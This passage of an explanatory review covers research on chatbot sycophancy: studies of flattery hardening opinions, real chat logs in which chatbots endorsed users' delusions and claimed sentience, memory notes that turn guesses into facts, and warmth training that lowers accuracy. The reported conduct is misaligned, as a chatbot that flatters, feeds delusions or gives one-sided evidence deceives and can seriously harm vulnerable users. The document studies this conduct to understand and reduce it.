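| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot. More of them also gave up early, and about 16% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guess. Losing people who were failing might have inflated the random group's success rate, but it would still be roughly a quarter if everyone who quit were counted as failing. The other differences in discovery are less certain. For instance, sequences that contradicted people's guesses did not help significantly more than sequences that fitted them.

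The default chatbot made people only slightly more confident. Most of the 62-point gap between it and the random chatbot comes from the random chatbot's users losing confidence when they saw surprising numbers. Just 6% of the default chatbot's users found the rule. The rest needed similar surprises, but they stayed about as confident as before.

Batista and Griffiths suggest that the default chatbot might have treated a stated guess as a request to check it, or produced sequences that continued the conversation smoothly, without trying to please anyone. They also tested a fifth version, which enthusiastically praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. They did not do noticeably worse than users of the default, which fits the idea that the choice of evidence does more harm than the praise.

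### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested opinions that people care about more than the answer to a number puzzle. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they felt, then had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot affirmed their view, questioned it, discussed it without special instructions, or talked about owning cats and dogs, depending on their group. Afterwards they rated their views again. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare instead.

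The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the reverse. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more convinced that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People considered these chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, which suggests that few people would have corrected for the flattery as the informed user in the simulation does.

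The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the person's view, and others affirmed or disputed it without giving any. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and certain, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation.

This suggests that the features users enjoy are partly separate from those that harden their beliefs. If a company kept the chatbot's friendly validation but had it give both sides of the evidence, users might lose less enjoyment than if the chatbot disagreed outright. The distinction may help explain why ordinary advice moderated people's choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, since that chatbot also raised some arguments against the user's first leaning.

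The study was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when Hedrih described it in January 2026. It measured attitudes just after a brief conversation, so any change may have faded within days. A more extreme view on gun control is also not a delusion, and it isn't necessarily wrong.

### Inside 19 delusional conversations

Evidence about beliefs that ruin people's lives has to come from people who already hold them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere, analyses 391,562 messages from 19 users. Some answered a survey for people whom chatbots had harmed psychologically, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion.

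About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method for travelling faster than light. After the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user became convinced they could see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another showed the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted a belief about sentient AI, and the chatbot dismissed the evidence. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

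Moore and colleagues wrote definitions for 28 kinds of message, then had a Gemini model read every message, along with the three before it, and score how well it fitted each definition. These are some of the rates, averaged across the 19 users:

| Kind of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% of the chatbot's |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% of the chatbot's |
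| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of the chatbot's |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of the chatbot's |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of the user's |

The figure for grand significance is probably too high. To check Gemini's labels, the researchers read 20 messages for each definition. Gemini had flagged 13 of the 20 for grand significance, and most human readers agreed with only four of those. If the same proportion held throughout, the true rate would be closer to 12%. That estimate is uncertain because the sample was small and the readers often disagreed with each other about this label. They confirmed a much larger share of the labels for affirmation (15 of 18) and claims of sentience (13 of 14).

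Moore and colleagues also examined whether each kind of message was linked to how long the conversation continued, comparing messages at the same relative point in their conversations. Conversations tended to continue longer after messages ascribing grand significance, which were among the seven kinds with the strongest links to length. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer on average.

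The analysis can't show that grand talk keeps people chatting, though a company might conclude that it does. It pools messages from different users and conversations, so one person who tends to have very long chats full of cosmic significance can create a link between grand talk and longer chats. One user supplied nearly a third of all the messages. Comparing long and short conversations by the same person would be more convincing, though the user's excitement on a particular evening could still explain both the length and the grand replies.

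Where the researchers could identify the model, most messages came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had research assistants read test conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. One described a GPT-4o conversation as full of "delusion reinforcement, and escalation", but said GPT-5 had calmed the user's more delusional impulses in another. A second assistant noticed GPT-5 correcting a user and feeding the delusion in the same sentence. The rates in the 19 logs are therefore a poor guide to newer models, though GPT-5 can still reinforce delusions.

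### Who influences whom?

If the chatbots had merely echoed these users, the users' delusions should have developed in the same way whatever the chatbots said. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested this with logs from the same number of users and nearly the same number of messages. Its statistical model uses earlier messages that endorsed a delusion to predict whether each later message will do so. The model estimates how strongly the user and the chatbot each influence the other's later messages and their own, with all four influences fading over time.

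The statistical model fitted the data much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The strongest accumulated influence was the chatbot's effect on its own later messages. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, while they raised the user's odds of doing so by nearly half.

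So once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, it tends to carry on doing so because it stays consistent with what it has already said. Making it less eager to agree with the user's latest message would not be enough to break this pattern, since it also has to be able to withdraw its own earlier claims. (A chatbot with memory might carry them into the next conversation as well.)

The order of events is better evidence of influence than a simple correlation, but a third factor can still affect both the user's messages and the chatbot's. If someone sleeps badly for a week and becomes more delusional, their messages may grow stranger, and the chatbot's replies may do the same just before the user's next delusional message. The labelling may also exaggerate the influence, because the model that labelled each message was also shown the three before it. It may have been more likely to label an ambiguous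 remark delusional if the chatbot had just said something delusional. Mehta and colleagues do not treat their result as proof of causation, and they did not model what happened when the chatbot refused or corrected the user.

### How many people does this affect?

OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania comes to 560,000 people out of 800 million. It is based on signs in messages, not diagnoses, and doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to those signs. When a condition is this rare, even a low error rate can account for most of the cases flagged. If a detector wrongly flagged only 4 users in every 10,000, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.07%.

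The estimate could equally be too low, since someone can hold a delusional belief for months without typing anything that reveals it. People with psychotic illnesses also use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else, so the rate would be above zero even if chatbots were harmless. To measure the harm, researchers would have to know how many of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT.

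Other counts start from people who have already linked their problems to a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths, and that families had filed five wrongful-death lawsuits, whose claims remain allegations. Moore and colleagues cite Olsen and others, who reviewed psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients whose notes indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Clinicians can judge such cases better than an automated detector, but they see only people who reach a clinic, and they may not ask about chatbots.

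Noshin and Sultana (2026) found in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* that about 2.56% of the discussion they analysed from ChatGPT's Reddit forum concerned delusions. They searched for keywords in posts about sycophancy and related problems, so the figure measures what people talked about rather than how many became deluded.

### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

Some of these people would probably have become ill anyway. Delusions have long involved the technology of their time. In 1919 Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that a machine was influencing them, in some cases through invisible wires attached to their beds. Mehta and colleagues note that radio and television later supplied material for delusions without necessarily causing them.

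Many chatbot users would develop psychosis by coincidence. Suppose that 25 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis for the first time each year. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 200,000 people a year, or nearly 4,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would have been discussing their new ideas with a chatbot as they fell ill. Three hundred documented cases therefore can't show that chatbots have raised the total.

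A person's history can make it less likely that their chatbot use and delusions merely coincided, without ruling it out. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no record of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. But on the chatbot's advice he also took more ketamine, which can itself cause psychotic symptoms. One of Noshin and Sultana's Reddit users described a friend who already had mental health problems and became psychotic after several months of using ChatGPT.

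Heavy use, even thousands of messages, may also be a symptom of illness. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep little, talk constantly and have grand ideas at three in the morning, when a chatbot is available but other people are asleep. This would explain some of the link between grand claims and long conversations, and Moore and colleagues accept that such messages could either promote heavy use or result from it.

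The way researchers found these cases limits what we can conclude from the logs. People join a support group for chatbot harm because they think a chatbot harmed them, and Moore and colleagues kept only the logs that contained delusions. Nobody knows how often GPT-4o told other heavy users that their ideas were historic. If it did so just as often to people who ignored it, such claims cannot be enough on their own to cause a delusion, although they might still harm someone who is vulnerable.

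None of these explanations rules out a contribution from the chatbot. Odd beliefs are fairly common, and Mehta and colleagues point out that clinical delusions differ from them mainly in how convinced, preoccupied and distressed the person is. A chatbot could make someone more convinced of, and more preoccupied with, an odd idea they would have had anyway. A friend might have expressed doubt, but *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that a chatbot tends to adapt to the user's tone and way of interpreting events. Even if the person would have become ill anyway, a year of flattering replies could make the illness last longer or do the person more harm.

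The experiments give good evidence that one-sided agreement makes people more certain of ordinary opinions. The logs make it plausible that the same process worsens some delusions, particularly since the chatbots endorsed them so often. Researchers don't know how often chatbots create a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, and they can't ethically find out by trying to make people delusional. But a company could learn a good deal from a randomised trial of a chatbot that challenges users more.

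## How does memory change what a chatbot is willing to contradict?

Someone who has built up a strange theory in one long chat can open a new one. If the chatbot has no memory, he has to explain the theory from the beginning, which gives the chatbot another chance to question it. With memory, the theory may already be in the text that the model reads before his first message.

### How memory works

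Talking to a language model does not change it. When a chatbot "remembers" something, the company's software has put a note about it into the text that the model reads. This usually takes four steps:

1. A model reads the conversation and writes short notes about the user, such as "User is vegetarian".
2. The software stores the notes, and may merge them with older ones or overwrite those.
3. When the user starts a new conversation, the software picks which notes to use. It may take all of them or search for those closest in meaning to the new message.
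4. It inserts these notes into the model's instructions, above the user's message.

The notes can be separate facts, a profile of the user or summaries of past chats.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have memory. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT can write notes after each message, while Claude writes them at the end of a conversation. People who got the chatbots to reveal their system prompts found that these products usually insert the same set of notes every time, without searching for relevant ones. A note about the encryption formula would therefore be there even when the man asks for a pasta recipe. This evidence comes from outsiders, and the companies can change the design without telling anyone.

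ChatGPT users can switch memory off, or open a temporary chat that stays separate from their other conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* used temporary chats for this reason, so its comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 leaves out any effect memory might have had.

### Why memory helps a company keep its users

A chatbot that remembers a user is vegetarian can give her better recipes without her having to mention her diet each time, so she has more reason to come back. Memory also makes it harder for her to leave. Suppose a rival chatbot would be worth $3 a month more to her, but telling it everything the old one has on file would take two hours, which she values at $40. She would need more than 13 months to make up the loss, so she will probably stay. If the company let her export her notes, switching would take less time and the company would lose some of its hold on her.

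People may also come back because they feel known. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, users felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic chatbot that had no memory. A chatbot that remembered a user's sister was having an operation, and asked how it went, could presumably strengthen that feeling.

These benefits don't depend on flattery, since a chatbot can remember a nut allergy without endorsing anything false. But the software handles her allergy and the man's formula in the same way.

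### How a guess becomes a fact

A man writes to a chatbot, "I think I might have found a formula that breaks all encryption, but I've only tried it on a cipher from a puzzle book." The chatbot replies that this is interesting and suggests a harder test. The memory software then saves the note "User discovered a formula that breaks encryption." The note leaves out "I think", the puzzle book and the suggested test.

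A week later he asks, "Should I take unpaid leave to work on my project?" He doesn't repeat his doubts, because he is asking about leave. The model reads the note and the question, neither of which suggests that the formula might not work, and replies that a discovery of this importance deserves his full attention. He may take this as a second opinion, although the model is only repeating his own view without his doubts. The software adds another note: "User is taking leave to develop his encryption breakthrough."

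The formula is now common ground, researchers' term for information that both sides of a conversation treat as established. Between people, a claim normally becomes common ground only after the listener shows that they accept it. Here, nobody checked the claim or agreed to it. To contradict the man in the third week, the chatbot would have to go against its notes as well as his opinion.

A related error occurs when the chatbot makes a suggestion and the user ignores it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down all future sales pitches. In one version the user accepts, and in another the user moves on without answering. Weeks later a sales pitch arrives. The assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second. The researchers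 tested four models with four memory systems, and the best combinations got both cases right only 23% of the time.

Giving the assistant more information sometimes made it worse. When the researchers supplied the full text of the earlier proposals without stating whether the user had accepted them, a Qwen model with the memory system Mem0 acted on proposals the user had ignored 53% of the time, up from 26%. These were small, cheap models, and the proposals were the assistant's own rather than a user's guesses. But the error is of the same kind as in the example, because the software keeps a suggestion without keeping a record of whether anyone agreed to it.

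### Tests with and without memory

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) is based on real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used the researchers' chatbot, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, each taken from a Reddit post whose author the forum had blamed. The models answered with no background, with a student's whole chat history, or with a short profile that a model had written from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

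| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Estimated change with chat history | Estimated change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

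In three of the five models, a short user profile raised sycophancy far more than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Some of the effect also had nothing to do with the user, since sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro when the researchers filled the context with random conversations about facts and writing tasks. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that memory does not have to make a chatbot more agreeable.

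The students also rated explanations of ten political topics from two of the models. Access to a student's history brought the explanations closer to the student's own views only when the model could infer those views. In those cases, the shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Advice about personal conflicts has no answer key. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI company Writer, built a test with right answers for *Recalling Too Well*. It has 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which most people agree. For each one, a simulated user expresses a mistaken view in a conversation with a chatbot. A model then answers the question afresh, with either the whole conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system took from it. The researchers looked at questions that the model got right without any background, and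 counted how often it switched to the user's mistaken answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model had from the earlier conversation | Switched on science and medicine | Switched on moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The science figures are a better guide than the moral ones to how memory affects a model's answers about facts. The science rate roughly tripled but remained below 4%. The moral figures look alarming, but they are harder to interpret because a note about someone's moral views is ambiguous. A model that reads "User puts loyalty before honesty" may treat this as a value to respect when it gives advice, which is not quite the same as adopting a false belief.

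Bensal and colleagues traced much of the problem to how the memory systems write notes. Mem0 mostly records what the user says, so on the moral dilemmas, the later sycophancy rate was almost the same whether the chatbot had earlier supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With Zep, which keeps more of what the chatbot says, criticism cut the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. If the user admitted the mistake after criticism, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%.

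When a chatbot challenges an ordinary misconception, the user will often concede, and the memory system stores the concession. A person with a delusion is unlikely to concede, so a system like Mem0 may store the belief and drop the chatbot's objection. The chatbot could challenge the belief well every week and still start each new conversation with only the user's side of the argument.

Memory can also correct a model when the user is right. With a supportive chatbot and Mem0, accurate notes fixed 86.7% of the moral answers the model would otherwise have got wrong. But GPT-5.2 got about 95 out of 100 right without the notes, so there was little to fix. The notes would correct about 4.5 answers in 100 if the user were always right, and spoil about 41 if the user were always wrong. On these figures, they do more good than harm only if the user is right at least 90% of the time. The balance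 would be much better on subjects where users know more than the model, such as their own lives.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of sycophancy in *OP-Bench*. At the fact level, the chatbot accepts a false statement. At the value level, it takes the user's side in a moral or social dispute whatever the circumstances. At the memory level, it confirms something that the user never told it. They scored replies from 0 (fully sycophantic) to 100 (not sycophantic at all):

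| Model | Memory | Fact level | Value level | Memory level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 81 | 83 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mem0 | 44 | 51 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 89 | 88 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mem0 | 61 | 62 | 17 |

The memory-level scores are worrying because a real record ought to help a chatbot reject an invented one. If the man writes, "Remember when you checked my proof?", a chatbot with notes should be able to answer that its notes don't mention this. Instead, both models went along with false memories more often when they had notes. Hu and colleagues also looked at attention, a measure of how heavily a model weights each piece of text. After allowing for length, they found that models gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The models are old, and the researchers wrote the questions to invite agreement, so the drop in scores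 when memory is added is more informative than the scores themselves.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports a similar effect, with one model's accuracy on objective facts falling from 49% with no memory to 31% with the full earlier dialogue. Pulipaka and colleagues report the most dramatic figure, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on 200 sycophancy questions. But they used an automated search to find notes and questions that made models fail, and kept the ones that did. Their figure shows that such failures are easy to provoke in nearly every model, but it doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

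These experiments all concern ordinary mistakes, opinions and disputes. None follows people with delusions across conversations, with memory on for some and off for others, so the effect of memory on delusions is an inference.

### A single long conversation

A very long chat can also weaken a chatbot's safeguards, but for a different reason. In a long chat, the model can still read the man's doubts and its own objections, along with hundreds of excited messages, whereas memory gives it only a few sentences of notes. He can leave the long chat behind by opening a new one, but the model will still have the notes.

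Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of conversation length in *DelusionEval*. They used 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, taken from the same collection of logs as the earlier study of 19 users. After each of the person's messages, they had newer models write the next reply, and another model judged it. GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies, such as endorsing the user's delusion, 15.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o.

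These stretches had at most 20 messages. When the researchers gave the chatbots more of the original conversation, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, raised the rate of replies that fostered a personal bond by about 6, and lowered the rate of replies that discouraged harm by about 4. These estimates allow for how often the original chatbot had already behaved in the same way. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failure to discourage self-harm in users who had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Conversation length had no clear effect on sycophancy.

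The newer models were continuing conversations that had already gone wrong with another chatbot, usually GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 might have kept them from going so wrong if it had been used from the start. But the test reasonably approximates what happens when a company replaces its model and the user continues an old chat.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) instead used a simulated conversation in which the user believed that the observable world was a computer simulation. Five models replied at the first message, after 50 turns or after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini did worst, according to 404 Media. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for testing few models, controlling the script loosely and never making the chatbot itself part of the delusion. The last point matters because many users in the real logs formed beliefs about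 the chatbot.

### The amplification spiral

The psychiatrist Marc Augustin and his colleagues give personalisation a larger role in delusions. In a review of the research, they propose an "amplification spiral" in which the chatbot agrees too readily, copies the user's way of speaking, and tailors what it says to earlier conversations (Hindustan Times, *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*). Augustin argues that the copying and tailoring make people feel they are talking to someone rather than to a system.

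He also argues that sycophancy alone cannot explain the tailoring. Chatbots have rephrased and extended people's ideas, then told those people that they were unique and that their thoughts had great implications. A chatbot that extended the man's idea, rather than only agreeing with his formula, might tell him that it also explains why he was always bored at school. He would then have a story about himself to defend as well as a piece of mathematics.

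This account is plausible, but a review cannot show how much each part contributes. The theory also barely addresses which evidence the chatbot picks. That choice matters, because in experiments by Rathje and colleagues one-sided facts hardened people's opinions more than validation did. Memory could make the selection more one-sided, because a chatbot with notes on a user's beliefs can choose facts that fit them before the user has said anything.

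### Profiles that users did not want to see

Memory may also have made chatbots more sycophantic because users disliked what it recorded about them. During the controversy over GPT-4o, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT's memory was originally meant to let users see and edit the profiles it made of them. According to The Decoder, he recalled that people were "ridiculously sensitive" to notes such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the profiles had to be hidden. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," he added, referring to feedback training that rewarded flattery. He said his own profile had upset him too.

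This claim comes from one insider, who worked for Microsoft rather than OpenAI. OpenAI did not mention hurt feelings about profiles when it explained the April 2025 update, but both accounts could be true, since hurt users give bad ratings. His story is also about a chatbot's judgement of someone's character, and people might react less strongly to being told that their formula had failed a test.

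Parakhin also wrote that switching memory off does not undo sycophancy a model has learned in training. The results from Jain and colleagues fit this, because the five models gave sycophantic replies to between 30% and 73% of the dilemmas even when they had no background. A user who turns memory off to get franker answers may remove the sycophancy that the notes add, but can still get sycophantic replies.

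### What memory could help a chatbot notice

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has bipolar disorder. Two months later, he writes at four in the morning that he has hardly slept since Sunday and has never felt so clear-headed. Without memory, the chatbot would have no reason to treat him as anything but an enthusiastic person with an idea. If it remembers his diagnosis, it has reason to ask about his sleep and whether he has spoken to his doctor. There is some evidence that this kind of information helps. *AI Psychosis: Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?* (2026) found that conversations escalated much less when the model received a score of how much delusion-related language the user was currently producing.

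Memory could also reduce false alarms. Among a million users, about 700 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, based on OpenAI's figure of 0.07%. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and nearly 10,000 wrongly, so only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. With memory, the company could act only when someone had triggered the detector in three separate weeks. If people's signs lasted that long and the detector's errors were independent from week to week, it would still catch 510 of the 700 (0.9³ is 0.729) and wrongly flag about one person.

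False alarms in different weeks would not be independent, because a novelist working on a conspiracy thriller would trigger the detector every week. If one user in a thousand were like the novelist, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and only a third of all alarms would be genuine. That is still far better than 6%, but three weeks is a long time to wait if someone is in danger.

A chatbot may also bring up a stored diagnosis where it doesn't belong. In a separate part of their test, Pulipaka and colleagues checked whether notes from one part of a person's life affected answers about another. The median failure rate was 53%, on questions they had again selected to be hard. If a man once mentioned bipolar disorder, his chatbot might treat a reasonable plan to change jobs as a symptom. He would be right to find that insulting, and he might stop telling it things.

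### Better ways to store a belief

The most direct remedy is to record the user's claim as his belief, not as fact. The note could read "User believes his formula breaks encryption. He has tested it only on a puzzle-book cipher, and the chatbot suggested a harder test." This is about three times as long as the original note, but it keeps everything the chatbot would need to question him later.

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 that go some way towards this. They measured sycophancy on the moral dilemmas, and also gave each version a separate test of how well it recalled facts from long conversations:

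| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy | Accuracy on recall test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that notes may contain opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Take notes on the chatbot's messages as well as the user's | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replace the notes with a summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as compressed as ordinary notes, so length alone does not explain their better results. A company could apparently reduce sycophancy a lot without losing the recall that makes memory useful to its customers. But the summaries had no way to resolve contradictions that build up over months, and the version with notes on both sides often recorded the chatbot's correction as something the user believed.

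Labels help only if the model uses them. When Chen and colleagues added labels showing which proposals the user had accepted, the share of paired cases that DeepSeek got right rose from 7% to 41%, and Qwen's from 9% to 34%. Gemini hardly improved. Even with the labels, every model failed most of the time, so a company would also have to train its model to rely less on unconfirmed notes.

Another option is to leave the notes out whenever the user asks whether something is true. The model could judge the formula first, then use the notes to explain the result in terms that suit the man. This should recover much of the accuracy that models lost in *OP-Bench*. But the software would have to recognise that a belief is at stake, and "Should I take unpaid leave?" does not look like a question about cryptography. Filtering out unhelpful notes has had mixed results. Of the five methods Hu and colleagues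 tested, those that most reduced misuse of memory tended to make the chatbot worse at remembering things it should have used.

Notes could also expire. This suits temporary states, such as "User is angry with his brother", which may no longer be true within days. Expiry is less useful for a delusion, because someone who talks about his formula every day will renew the note every day. It could even do harm if it deleted the result of a failed test while the belief remained. A company would do better to let unsupported claims expire and keep the evidence against them, although nobody in these studies has tried it.

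User review fits best with people's rights over their own data, and it works well for mistakes about the user. If the notes list a vegetarian as a vegan, she will correct them. But user review cannot catch a mistake that the user shares. The man will see nothing wrong with "User discovered a formula that breaks encryption", and he may well delete "Formula failed on ten messages". The company could let him delete either note but record any correction he makes as a claim, such as "User says that the test was rigged".

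## How do warmth, persona and a choice of styles affect agreement?

The company also decides how a chatbot talks to a user, whatever it remembers about him. Experiments on language models suggest that making a chatbot friendlier can also make it less accurate and more inclined to agree, unless the company works to prevent this. In principle, a friendly chatbot could still tell the man with the encryption formula that his test failed.

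### Persona as a setting and as a product

General-purpose assistants let users choose a persona, such as the "candid" and "friendly" personalities in ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI hopes this control will keep people coming back.

Companion apps sell a persona. Replika gives each user a companion "who cares", while Character.ai and PolyBuzz offer millions of characters to talk to. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and adverts. A user who stops liking her Replika has little reason to open the app, whereas ChatGPT can still fix her spreadsheet even if she finds it cold.

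Many people use general assistants for company too. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom and found that a third had used AI, mostly general assistants, for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year.

### Five models trained to be warm

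In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a model warmer makes it less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, so that the replies sounded warmer. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, a small and a large Llama model, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

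An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions for GPT-4o. The instructions were to keep every fact, express empathy, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend. They did not include endorsing anyone's opinions.

The researchers asked the original and warm versions of each model 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. All the questions had known answers. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the subject, and the warm versions did worse on all four:

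| Subject | Extra wrong answers from warm models |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages and presumably describes particular models or kinds of question. In an example on the Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study (2026), most models asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack will confirm that the claim is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

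The researchers then added a sentence to the questions about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the chatbot or how much depended on the answer. When the user sounded sad, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user looked up to the chatbot. Many sad people are likely to use a companion app, so its average error rate on ordinary test questions could understate how often it makes mistakes with them.

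Finally, they added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both versions made more errors, but the warm models were now 11 points worse than the originals, compared with 6.8 points when the question included neither a belief nor an emotion. So about 4 of the 11 points come from a greater tendency to agree with the user, and the other 7 are errors that warmth causes even without an opinion to agree with.

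Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest that models may learn to soften the truth from human conversation, in which people often do so to be kind. Du and colleagues distinguish empathy, which involves understanding someone's situation and feelings, from sycophancy, which only resembles it. Because the two can look much the same in writing, a model that learns from warm text may pick up both.

### Was warmth the cause?

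Almost any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers checked whether something other than warmth explained the errors. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but warmth still added 7 points to the error rate after the researchers allowed for length.

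In the most convincing check, three of the models were trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The training procedure therefore doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors, and a company can apparently offer a brisk, professional tone with little or no loss of accuracy.

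The researchers also tried asking for warmth in the system prompt, without any training. The effects were similar but smaller and less consistent, although performance fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in the larger Llama when users stated false beliefs. This test is the closest guide to what will happen if a company creates a "friendly" setting by adding instructions to a finished model.

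One weakness is that the researchers compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the full set could have softened a fact, and the models could have learned to do the same. The cold replies also differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. For example, they were more concise.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's version of warmth also included reassurance and validation. The experiment is strong evidence that this combination reduces accuracy, but it doesn't show that every kind of friendliness would. Large companies also use more elaborate training, which can reward accuracy as well as warmth. The researchers reply that many makers of companion and counselling apps will probably use simple methods like those in the experiment.

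### Friendliness and agreement, varied separately

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang varied praise and agreement independently. They had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. Every version of the chatbot began with a balanced overview. Some versions kept giving both sides, while others switched to arguing for the side the user favoured. Half of each kind also praised the user.

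Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale:

| Tone | Kept giving both sides | Moved to the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

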